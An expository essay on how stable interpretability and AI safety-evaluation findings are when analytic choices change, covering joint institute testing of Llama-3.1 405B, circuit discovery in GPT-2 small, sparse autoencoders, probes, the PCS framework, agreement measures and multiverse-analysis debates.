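# Do interpretability and safety-evaluation findings hold up when the analysis changes?

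## Findings about language models and the choices behind them

Large language models are programs that continue a text. Interpretability researchers look for the internal parts of a model that produce a behaviour, while evaluators score only what the model writes or does, for instance how often it refuses a dangerous request. Both kinds of work involve many choices, including which prompts to use, how to set up the model, and what counts as a right answer. Many of these are judgement calls, meaning that neither the question nor the data settle them. Another competent analyst could have chosen differently and might then have reported a different finding.

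### One model, one benchmark, three scores

In October and November 2024, the government-backed AI safety institutes of the US, UK and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used GSM8K, a public set of school maths word problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning before answering, and the US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples. The three teams' scores, published that November in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, differed by more than five percentage points.

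The teams swapped code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. The first was output parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. A parser that looks in the wrong place marks a correct answer wrong. The second was the token limit, a cap on how much the model may write (a token is a word or a piece of one). A tight cap can cut the model off before it reaches an answer. The model stayed the same, but once the teams had aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, next to 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK. The US and UK scores still differed by 1.6 points, more than the sum of their margins (0.5 and 0.6).

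*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 essay by a newcomer from medicine, compares this to three laboratories running the same assay on the same blood sample and getting different results because nobody had standardised how to read it. The analogy seems fair for the maths test, where the problem was close to a simple fault, but it fits the pilot's other comparison less well.

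The UK, Singapore and US institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which the passage does not answer some of the questions. The UK team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US team asked the model to write out its reasoning, spent extra time tuning the instructions, and got 82.7. Debugging will not close that gap, because how much help to give the model depends on whether the tester wants to measure its best performance or what an ordinary user would get, and the benchmark doesn't specify which. The institutes' remedy was to report the spread of scores across prompting strategies. This is a small-scale version of multiverse analysis, which means running an analysis under many defensible sets of choices and reporting all the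 results.

Two more joint exercises followed. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, in which Singapore's institute gave two open models safety prompts in ten languages. Human annotators and a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) both graded the replies. Their grades differed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common disagreement, the reply opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content, and the judge model graded it as acceptable. These figures come from a single run per language.

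The third exercise, with results in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that one judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. But in a separate part of the exercise, on hacking tasks, teams changed one setting at a time, and most of the changes had little effect. Rewording the agent's prompt or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. A higher temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) hurt one model's performance but didn't affect the other's. The choice of benchmark mattered most. So a choice that looks minor can change a score by six points or hardly at all, and the exercises offer no rule for predicting which.

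In July 2026 the same group of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. Under the guide, evaluators should record the sampling settings, the company that serves the model, the number of trials, the grader and how they combine the results. The guide mostly concerns tests of capability. It does not cover tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and many safety evaluations are of this kind.

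### What there is to find inside a model

Evaluators at least agree on what they are looking at, which is text. Interpretability researchers look at activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text. (The weights, by contrast, stay fixed once training ends.) For each token the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with layer normalisation left out, the stream after layer ℓ is

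$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output is in. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. Everything adds to one shared stream, so a component can in principle draw on the output of any component in an earlier layer. Each such connection is an edge. After the last layer the model turns the stream into logits, one number for each possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

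A circuit is a subset of these components and edges that a researcher claims carries out some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example, from GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is convenient because the right answer is one token and the names, places and objects are easy to vary.

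To find the heads responsible they relied on a form of activation patching, which in outline takes three runs.

1. **Clean run.** Give the model the sentence about Mary and John and record the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. **Corrupted run.** Give it the same sentence with three unrelated names, say "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The grammar is intact, but no name repeats, so the clue has gone. Save the activations.
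3. **Patched run.** Run the clean sentence again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one from the corrupted run, and let the later layers recompute. If the preference for "Mary" shrinks, that component was carrying something the task needs.

Patching can also run in the other direction, copying a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether this restores the right name. Wang and colleagues used a finer version, path patching, which changes the signal only along chosen routes out of a head, and they averaged the results over many sentences. Working backwards from the output, they found three late heads that copy a name to the output. Four earlier heads steer those three away from the repeated name, and still earlier heads detect the repetition. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. The algorithm they inferred from it is to list the names, drop any that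 occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

To check the circuit, the team ablated the heads outside it. Ablation means replacing a component's activity with a neutral or altered value to see what the model loses. They used mean ablation, which replaced each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. They found that replacing the output with zero gave noisy results, and if later layers depend on a head's usual output, zeroing it is itself a disturbance. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 of it, a faithfulness of 87%.

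That number depends on several judgement calls. The team counted only attention heads as parts and left every MLP layer running. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them after the first destroyed the ability. The team also chose how to measure performance, and how good the model appears at this task depends a good deal on the measure. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% from its own run of the same model on the task.

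### Features, probes and behavioural scores

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for directions in activation space instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In the standard version an encoder $E$ turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z = E(h)$, a decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from them, and training minimises

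$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

averaged over a large body of text. The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second punishes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Nothing in the data dictates $\lambda$. Another common design drops it and simply keeps the $k$ strongest features, and Barez and colleagues cite values of $k$ from 32 to 150. The features come out without names. A person or another model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a label, so that a direction active on compliments and near zero elsewhere becomes the "praise" feature.

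A seed is a number that fixes random choices in a study. In an SAE study it usually sets the SAE's random initial weights, in a circuit study it may set which prompts the analyst draws, and in an evaluation it may set which answers the model gives. Readers therefore learn little from "we tried five seeds" unless they know what the seeds controlled.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher might record the activations on a few hundred statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", then fit a logistic regression that separates the true statements from the false ones. If the regression also works on new statements, the researcher reports that the model represents truth along the direction the regression found. But this result shows only that the information can be read from the activations.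 Testing whether the model uses that information requires a causal intervention such as patching or ablation.

Behavioural evaluations don't require access to a model's internals. The GSM8K results are behavioural, as are those of the ten-language exercise, in which human annotators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

The table sets out the main choices behind each kind of finding.

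| Finding | Data | Method | Reading the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Task and sentence templates; how to corrupt a prompt; seed for the prompts drawn | Which parts count (heads, MLP layers, edges); direction of patching; zero or mean ablation, and the mean over what | Logit difference, probability or accuracy; how large an effect earns a part its place; how much faithfulness is enough |
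| SAE feature | Text that supplies the activations; layer and site in the model | Type of SAE; dictionary size; $\lambda$ or $k$; length of training; seed for initial weights | How many top passages to read; who writes the label; what test the label must pass |
| Probe | Labelled statements and their wording; split between training and test | Layer and token position; type of classifier and its penalty; seed for the split | Accuracy or another metric; cut-off between "true" and "false"; which baseline to beat |
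| Behavioural score | Benchmark and language; prompt wording; worked examples | Model version and provider; temperature; token limit; reasoning effort; safeguards on or off; tools; seed and number of answers sampled | Parser, judge model or human; the grader's instructions; average over attempts or best attempt |

Evaluators cannot hold some of these choices fixed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model's output varies even when the temperature is set to zero to make it repeatable, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

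### Object, function and conclusion

If a second analyst makes different choices from the table and gets a different result, any of three things may have changed, and they are easy to confuse. The first is the object the analysis identifies, such as a list of attention heads or a direction in activation space. The second is the object's function, or what it does when tested, such as how much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces or how well a probe classifies new statements. The third is the conclusion, which is the claim the researcher makes about the model.

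The indirect-object study shows that two different circuits can appear to do the same thing on one test and differ on another. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit, without the heads that act as backups and the heads that push against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so by that measure it was at least as faithful as the full circuit. Both circuits would also support the same conclusion, that the model drops the repeated name and outputs the other. But when the team removed sets of heads from both the circuit and the model, the smaller circuit failed in cases where the model still worked, because the model had backup heads and the smaller circuit did not.

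Stability is the degree to which a stated conclusion stays the same under a stated set of reasonable changes to the data or the analysis, and it belongs to the last of the three. If a list of heads changes from one analysis to the next, that is no evidence of instability when the researcher claimed only that the model drops repeated names, but it is a serious problem when the claim was that these 26 heads, and no others, produce that behavior.

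The split between object, function and conclusion is less clear for behavioural scores, since they don't involve a specific internal part of the model. The object is the score itself, and the closest thing to a function is the set of answers the model wrote. The conclusion still has to be stated separately. When Singapore's GSM8K score for Llama-3.1 405B went from 89.9% to 96.2%, the conclusion that the model is good at school maths still held, but the conclusion that it gets one problem in ten wrong had overstated its error rate by a factor of more than two.

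## What it means for a finding to be stable

Statisticians have long been concerned with stability. In *Veridical data science* (2020), Bin Yu and Karl Kumbier name predictability, computability and stability as the minimum principles for a trustworthy analysis. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard appeal to the same principles in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) when they urge researchers to report how much their circuits vary.

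### Predictability, computability, stability

Yu and Kumbier's running example is a biologist who wants to know which molecules regulate a gene. The biologist has to choose how to normalise the raw measurements, which algorithm to use (such as a random forest or logistic regression), and how to identify the important molecules from the fitted model. Biological knowledge does not fully determine any of these choices.

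Predictability means testing a model on data it has not seen, and interpreting it only if it predicts that data well. This comes first because the biologist's conclusions are about the model, a mathematical object that may not resemble a cell. Stability also means little without this test, since a procedure that ignores the data and always names the same molecule is perfectly stable. The test involves judgement calls too, such as how to score errors and where to get the test data. For example, measurements from new cell lines show whether a relationship holds beyond the original batch, which held-out measurements from that batch cannot show.

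Computability means that someone can run the analysis, which is often difficult for circuits. Méloux and colleagues calculate that scoring every edge of a model exactly takes two model runs per edge per prompt. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so 100 prompts would need about 6.5 million runs. Researchers therefore use approximations, and choosing one is another judgement call. Some changes are rarely practical to test. Alaa and Yu (2024), in *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models*, point out that a hospital can reword its prompts but can rarely afford to retrain a model to see the effect of the developer's choices.

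The stability of a finding is how little it changes when the analyst changes the data or the method. A confidence interval covers part of this, because it describes how much an estimate would vary if the researcher drew another sample from the same distribution and analysed it in the same way. Yu and Kumbier treat that as a special case and also consider human choices, such as how to translate the question into an analysis, how to clean the data and which algorithm to run. They argue that without randomisation, the distribution is a mental construct that needs its own justification, and that researchers often take the resulting uncertainty seriously without providing one. They note that p-values as small as 10⁻⁸ are now common, although there are rarely enough data to calculate such numbers reliably.

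Analysts' choices can change a result, as sampling can. Rewolinski and Yu (2025) describe a test of this in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*. Students on a graduate course cleaned the same records of over 43,000 children with head injuries, following the same instructions and a clinician's advice. Some dropped nearly a third of the patients. Rewolinski and Yu then applied one fixed rule for ordering brain scans to the 19 cleaned datasets that students let them use. The rule's false negative rate, which reflects the serious injuries it missed, ranged from 0.05% to 0.38% across the datasets.

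For comparison, they bootstrapped each student's dataset 100 times, resampling it with replacement and repeating the analysis each time. The spread from cleaning was about as large as the spread from resampling. Its variance was larger than that of any single student's bootstrap, though a few outlying students account for part of this. More experienced analysts might have agreed more than these students did. But a confidence interval computed from one student's table would not have reflected the disagreement.

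### The inference procedure

Yu and Kumbier turn the principles into four steps. Their examples come from genomics and neuroscience, but the steps also apply to a question such as "in which layers does GPT-2 small detect the repeated name?" For that question, a circuit's faithfulness (how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when run alone) replaces predictive accuracy.

1. Formulate the problem. Decide what the analysis should output, the target $T(D,\lambda)$, where $D$ is the data and $\lambda$ the method. List the changes to the data and the methods $\Lambda$ to try, choose the test data, the error measure $\ell$ and the stability measure, and write down why each is appropriate. In the circuit case $D$ is a set of prompts, $\lambda$ covers the type of ablation and the metric, and $T$ is the layers in which the detecting heads sit.
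2. Screen out the methods that predict badly. With $h^{(\lambda)}$ the model that method $\lambda$ produces, and $x, y$ the test inputs and the right answers, keep only
$$\Lambda^* = \{\lambda \in \Lambda : \ell(h^{(\lambda)}, x, y) < \tau\}.$$
The cut-off $\tau$ might be an accepted baseline, or might admit every method that comes close to the best one. For circuits, this step removes methods whose circuits fail to reproduce the model's answers on held-out prompts.
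3. Compute the target for every surviving method on every altered dataset. Five methods and 100 bootstrap samples give 500 values of $T$.
4. Report the spread. For a single number, the 10th and 90th percentiles will do, and Yu and Kumbier call the result a perturbation interval. A more complicated target may need a plot.

When methods that all predict well disagree, Yu and Kumbier advise interpreting only the results those methods share. An analyst who finds the target unstable will be tempted to define a new one, and with enough tries some target will look stable by luck. To guard against this, Yu and Kumbier recommend searching for stable targets on one part of the data and checking them on another.

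I think the cut-off in the second step is the weak point. If it is loose, bad methods inflate the spread. If it is very strict, it may admit only a few near-copies of one method, whose agreement is weak evidence. Yu and Kumbier tested the procedure on six kinds of simulated data, where the task was to pick out the variables that really mattered. It compared favourably with two standard methods, but they say other researchers need to vet it well beyond their own cases.

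In Rewolinski and Yu's account, the current version applies the checks at six stages, from formulating the problem to communicating the results. Predictability has become a broader "reality check". Where there is nothing to predict, the analyst may ask whether a pattern found in one part of the data reappears in another, or whether it fits what experts already know. This matters for sparse autoencoders, whose features have no right answers to compare against. Rewolinski and Yu also want analysts to choose the stability measure in advance, as they would an accuracy measure, and to carry several cleaned versions of the data through the whole analysis. They suggest that analysts consider combining the models that pass instead of choosing one, but they don't insist on it, since a short decision tree that a doctor can explain may be better than an ensemble in an emergency department.

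They suggest guarding against wishful reading by hiding which method produced each result, or by mixing in fake results and checking whether an expert can pick out the real ones. An interpretability researcher could do the same with feature labels.

### Stable with respect to what?

"Stable" on its own is an incomplete description, like "nearby". A finding is stable relative to a conclusion, a set of changes, a measure of agreement and a threshold. Call one complete set of choices, enough to run the analysis once, a specification. Let $S$ be the set of specifications under consideration, $C(s)$ the conclusion that specification $s$ leads to, $A$ a measure of agreement and $t$ a threshold. The finding is stable if

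$$A(\{C(s) : s \in S\}) \ge t.$$

$S$ should contain only defensible specifications, meaning ones an analyst could justify if they were the only ones run.

Changing any of the four can reverse the verdict, as a large project in the social sciences shows. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), 457 analysts reanalysed the data behind 100 published claims. At least five analysts worked on each claim, each using whatever method they judged best. The reanalyses reached the original conclusion 74% of the time. But only 34% gave an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% gave one within 0.20.

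The threshold for calling a claim robust matters just as much. If every analyst must confirm a claim, 34% of the claims were robust, compared with 80% if more than half of the analysts is enough. I don't see how anyone could use the data to decide which figure should be the main result.

For circuits, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. For regulatory filings, Mahale wants at least 80% of specifications to yield the same statement, even at the loosest tolerance. These thresholds are conventions, like 0.05 for p-values, and Méloux and colleagues say that a principled threshold needs wider discussion.

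### Reproducibility, replication, significance and truth

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines "reproducibility" as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" as getting them from new data that bear on the same question. Stability falls between the two, and means getting consistent results when the analyst keeps the question but varies the method or resamples the data. Singapore's institute's score on the maths test was presumably reproducible, in that rerunning the original code would have given about 89.9% again, but it rose by six points when the settings changed.

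A finding can have one of these properties and lack another. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the wider programme that included the 100 reanalysed claims. Repeating the original analysis reproduced the result at least approximately for 74% of 143 papers, and exactly for 54%. Studies with new data replicated 49% of 164 papers, with effects less than half the original size on average. Across the programme, the different measures were only weakly related.

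Statistical significance is calculated under one specification. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming that there is no real effect and that the statistical model is right, so it does not show what a different model would have given. More data will usually shrink the p-value of a real effect, but will not necessarily make different analysts' results agree more closely. In Aczel and colleagues' project, the distribution of sample sizes was nearly the same for reanalyses that matched the original effect size and those that did not.

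It makes little sense to compute a p-value across specifications as if each were a new observation. Mahale declines to compute one because the specifications are a grid that somebody designed.

A stable finding can still be false. In Yu and Kumbier's formulation, a causal relationship implies predictability and stability over many conditions, "but not vice versa". If all three institutes had used the same tight token limit on the maths test, their scores would have agreed, but all of them would have been too low. Varying the other settings cannot reveal a bias that every specification shares. *Probing the Stochastic Machine* (Zheng, 2026) gives a subtler example from a debate about lawyers who ask language models for the ordinary meaning of a legal term. A model may answer very consistently, but it estimates how words tend to follow one another in its training text, which is not the ordinary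 meaning the lawyer wanted.

Stability is still useful for deciding what to test next. Yu, Kumbier and their collaborators used it together with predictive accuracy to find pairs of molecules that act jointly on genes, and published physical experiments had already confirmed 80% of the pairs they found.

An unstable finding can also be partly true. Ten specifications might return ten different circuits of 20 edges each, with the same 10 edges in every circuit and the other 10 never recurring. The claim that a particular set of 20 edges performs the task would then fail whenever the specification changed, but the claim that the 10 shared edges are involved would hold under all ten. Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility of a stable "functional core" with a changing periphery, and note that their overlap measure would not reveal it because it gives every edge equal weight. However, the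 core might appear in every circuit only because all ten specifications shared some choice, such as the kind of ablation.

They also warn that instability alone does not establish non-identifiability, where several explanations fit the evidence equally well however much data there is. Non-identifiability would be expected to produce instability, but small samples and crude approximations produce it too, and better methods could in principle reduce the instability from those two sources.

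### Measures of agreement

Different measures suit the object an analysis finds, what that object does, and the conclusion. For objects that are sets, such as the edges of a circuit, the usual choice is the Jaccard index, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two 20-edge circuits that share 10 edges have 30 distinct edges between them, so $J = 10/30 \approx 0.33$, even though half of each circuit's edges match. They would need to share 18 edges to reach a threshold of 0.8. Differences in size also lower the index. A 20-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 200-edge circuit scores only 0.1.

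Whether an index of 0.33 is high depends on the overlap expected by chance. If two analysts each picked $k$ items at random from $n$, the expected index would be about $k/(2n-k)$, a baseline that Mahale uses. For circuits of 20 edges out of GPT-2 small's 32,491, this baseline is 0.0003, so an index of 0.33 is about a thousand times chance. For circuits of 72 attention heads out of the model's 144, the baseline is $72/216$, or 0.33, so the same index is no better than chance. Even the thousandfold difference is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any shared signal beats a baseline near zero.

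For conclusions, the pairwise flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different conclusions. If $n_c$ of $N$ specifications lead to conclusion $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

If ten specifications split 6, 3 and 1 among three conclusions, the flip rate is $F = 1 - (6\times5 + 3\times2)/(10\times9) = 0.6$. The modal share, the fraction of specifications that yield the most common conclusion, is also 0.6 here, but only by coincidence. With a split of 6 and 4, the modal share stays at 0.6 but the flip rate drops to 0.53, because the four specifications outside the majority now all yield the same conclusion.

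With $k$ possible conclusions and many specifications, the flip rate cannot exceed $1 - 1/k$. A rate of 0.5 is therefore the worst possible result for a yes-or-no conclusion and a middling one for a conclusion with ten options. (With few specifications it can go slightly higher. A split of 4, 3 and 3 gives 0.73, against a nominal ceiling of 0.67.)

Both measures depend heavily on which analyses are included. Adding ten trivial variants of the majority's analysis to the split of 6, 3 and 1 makes it 16, 3 and 1. The flip rate falls to 0.35 and the modal share rises to 0.8, although the variants add no real evidence. Neither measure shows which conclusion is correct, since the one analyst who disagrees may be the only one who avoided a shared mistake.

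To compare what two circuits do, a researcher can run both on the same items and count how often they are both right or both wrong. High accuracy inflates this count. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of items, with independent errors, agree on $0.9\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.1 = 82\%$ of them. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

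where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from the two accuracies if the errors were independent. Here both are 0.82, so $\kappa = 0$. If the circuits each miss 10 items in 100 and six of the misses coincide, agreement rises only to 92%, but kappa rises to 0.56.

Kappa becomes erratic when errors are very rare. If two circuits each miss one item in 100, kappa is 1 when they miss the same item and about −0.01 when they miss different items.

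For numbers such as effect sizes, one measure of stability is the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean, $CV = \sigma/|\mu|$. It has no units, so it can be compared across quantities measured in different units. If ablating an edge lowers a score by 0.4 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, the CV is 0.5. If the average is 0.1 with the same standard deviation, the CV is 2, and the edge's effect on a given prompt is hard to predict. The CV becomes uninformative as the mean approaches zero. Analysts should also say what varies, because an effect with a CV of 1 across individual prompts has a CV of only about 0.1 when averaged over 100 independent prompts.

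Barez and colleagues' review of interpretability for AI safety makes stability one of five dimensions for judging interpretability claims and suggests three measures for it. One of these, cross-seed agreement, is the average similarity between pairs of results when a method is run with several seeds. For SAE features, similarity can be measured by pairing the features of two dictionaries one-to-one by how closely their directions match. Because the pairs are chosen to be as similar as possible, even unrelated dictionaries will tend to score above zero, so this measure also needs a chance baseline.

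Hyperparameter sensitivity is the highest result minus the lowest across a set of reasonable settings, divided by the mean result. Results of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 give 0.5. Trying more settings can widen the gap between highest and lowest but never narrow it, so more thorough testing tends to make a finding look less stable.

Paraphrase consistency takes a prompt, rewords it several times and measures the effect $s$ of ablating a component under each wording. For one prompt the score is

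$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]} = \frac{1}{1 + CV^2},$$

and the final figure is the average over prompts. The right-hand side, which holds whenever the mean effect isn't zero, shows that this is the coefficient of variation in another form. Effects of 1 and 3 under two wordings have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the score is 0.8. Effects of 0.001 and 0.003 also score 0.8, and a component that hardly matters can therefore look very consistent. Barez and colleagues cover that gap with a separate dimension, causal validity, which includes whether the behaviour needs the component and whether the component is enough to produce it. None of the three formulas directly compares the conclusions researchers draw, although their protocol does require key claims to stay consistent across the same changes.

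## Which changes to an analysis are reasonable

Two analyses that answer different questions can give different results without either result being unstable. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) uses an invented study of whether inflammation causes depression. In this example, inflammation increases depression both directly and by causing pain. An analyst who holds pain constant estimates the direct effect, while an analyst who ignores pain estimates the total effect. Their results should differ because they have different estimands, the statistical term for the quantities analysts are trying to estimate.

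Researchers sometimes count such differences as instability. Del Giudice and Gangestad criticise a 2015 study that related various factors to the risk of death while adjusting for every combination of 13 other variables, such as diabetes and physical activity. Adjusting for diabetes may remove a bias or part of the effect under study, and in either case the estimate should change, possibly by a lot.

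### Defensible and equivalent

Requiring every specification to be defensible does not solve this problem, since both analyses of inflammation are defensible. *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), therefore distinguishes defensible specifications from equivalent ones. A specification is defensible if it can stand alone, for instance in peer review. Specifications are equivalent if an analyst can reasonably treat them as interchangeable by a stated criterion, such as measuring the same thing.

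Their example is performance on a behavioural task. Researchers commonly score it either as the proportion of correct answers or as $d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$, which corrects for a tendency to say yes ($z$ converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve). Suppose the task is to say whether each item has been seen before, and half the items have. Someone who says yes to 90% of the old items and 50% of the new ones gets 70% right, and so does someone with rates of 70% and 30%, but their $d'$ scores are 1.28 and 1.05. Both measures are defensible, but they are not equivalent, because the proportion correct measures overall accuracy while $d'$ measures sensitivity.

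Analysts have to judge whether the specification as a whole is defensible. A strict rule for discarding outliers may be fine by itself, but not when the sample is small and the statistical model is complex.

Which standard to use depends on the purpose. It makes sense to include every defensible specification when trying to find out why published studies disagree, because other researchers will have used them. To find out whether one particular effect is robust, Short and colleagues recommend considering the narrower set of equivalent specifications. They also allow analysts to test equivalence on the data by checking whether two specifications give similar enough results on a chosen criterion. That criterion should not be the finding itself, because the analyst would then discard every specification that disagreed and report that the rest agreed.

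### Known to be equivalent, known not to be, or uncertain

Del Giudice and Gangestad sort analytic decisions into three types.

- Type E (principled equivalence): there is good reason to expect the alternatives to give the same answer, apart from noise. They belong together in one multiverse.
- Type N (principled nonequivalence): some alternatives are better than others for estimating the effect of interest. Analysts should leave out the worse ones or run them separately.
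- Type U (uncertainty): there is no good reason to expect either, or the analyst suspects a difference but cannot tell which alternative is better. Analysts should run the alternatives separately and treat the results as exploratory.

Alternative analyses are not equivalent when they measure different things, or when one measures the same thing less well. One multiverse analysis of teenagers' well-being included over 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that one full questionnaire of 25 items had a reliability (the share of variation in scores that is signal) of about 0.80, compared with 0.14 for a single item. Alternatives can also estimate different effects, such as the direct and total effects of inflammation, or differ in precision. In a study of wealth and generosity, different exclusion rules left between 114 and 300 people, and the smaller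 samples were more likely to miss a real effect.

Researchers who don't know which alternative is better shouldn't assume that the choice doesn't matter. Del Giudice and Gangestad showed the damage this mistake can do by simulating their depression study. They generated data on 300 people in which inflammation had a true direct effect of 0.20 on depression, though imperfect measures of inflammation would lower the estimate somewhat. They then ran all 1,216 combinations of 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27% of the effects were statistically significant, including some that were negative. Anyone who took the average of this multiverse as a robust estimate would wrongly conclude that inflammation has no effect on depression.

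Much of the trouble came from controlling for fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, which makes fatigue a collider (a common effect of two variables). Among equally tired people, those without inflammation are more likely to be depressed, since something else must explain their tiredness. Controlling for fatigue therefore creates a spurious negative link between inflammation and depression. Half of the specifications controlled for fatigue, and these tended to give negative effects.

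Del Giudice and Gangestad went through the decisions one at a time and kept two measures of inflammation, three outlier rules and a fixed set of other controls, which makes six specifications. They supposed that the researchers would not know whether fatigue was a collider or a step between inflammation and depression, and the data fit both accounts equally well. They therefore built two multiverses, one with fatigue as a control and one without, so that readers get two answers, each resting on a stated causal assumption, instead of an average of a right answer and a wrong one.

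Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, accept that these distinctions may be sensible in theory but expect Type U decisions to be common in practice, because social scientists are often unsure what causes what. Different researchers may then construct different multiverses. Worse, a researcher who has not registered the analysis in advance could classify alternatives by whether they support the desired result. To guard against this, Del Giudice and Gangestad would have researchers justify each classification with evidence or theory, which at least gives critics stated reasons to dispute.

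### The dispute over 3.6 billion estimates

Mistakes about which options are reasonable multiply when decisions are combined. Five decisions with two options each give 32 specifications, and if one option is better every time, only one of the 32 uses the better option throughout. Much larger multiverses are now possible, and a dispute in political science was about how many of their specifications should be included.

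Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, calculated over 3.6 billion estimates. For the generosity of welfare states, they took 18 variables from earlier research and used all 262,143 possible combinations of them as controls. They combined these with seven groups of countries, three periods, six measures of generosity, four ways of adjusting for fixed differences between countries and years, and three kinds of standard error. Most of the variables were statistically significant (p below 0.1) in only 20% to 40% of the estimates, and almost all had significant positive effects in some estimates and significant negative effects in others. The results for trust in institutions, which came from a much larger survey, were more robust. Across the four topics they studied, the choice of sample and outcome measure affected the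 results more than the choice of controls.

In *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science*, a summary for a wider audience, Ganslmeier and Vlandas call the choices "reasonable and equally defensible". This wording combines the two standards. Even if every choice is defensible, the specifications must all estimate the same effect for a spread of results to show that the effect is fragile.

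The sociologist Katrin Auspurg made roughly this objection in a letter to the journal. Rohrer and colleagues report that in her reanalysis, many of the models were no longer justified once she had chosen a clear estimand, and those models had produced much of the variation. The variation in the original multiverse therefore reflected uncertainty about the question as well as the answer. Auspurg also objects to combining specifications mechanically and selecting them by how well they fit, according to Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), a notice from her own department.

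Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, answer that researchers disagree about which analysis choices are justified. Controlling for a collider causes bias, but so can leaving out a variable that matters. The fixed-effects model that Auspurg favours can make bias worse. Researchers on democracy use several indices that often differ, and none is clearly the best. Ganslmeier and Vlandas add that even in Auspurg's restricted set of models, over 65% of the coefficients for the effect of union density on social spending were not significant.

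The 65% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a non-significant coefficient may still point the same way as the others. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a study which had found that countries with more Chinese trade have more news coverage of China. The estimate was positive in all 144 specifications, although some of the 95% intervals included zero. Ganslmeier and Vlandas do not report how many of the coefficients in Auspurg's set were negative.

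Ganslmeier and Vlandas found much the same pattern when they looked only at the best-fitting 10% of models, but Auspurg also seems right that good fit does not show that a model estimates the right thing. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation, fatigue had the strongest correlation with depression of any variable (0.65), so choosing models by fit would favour those that include fatigue, even though including it biases the estimate.

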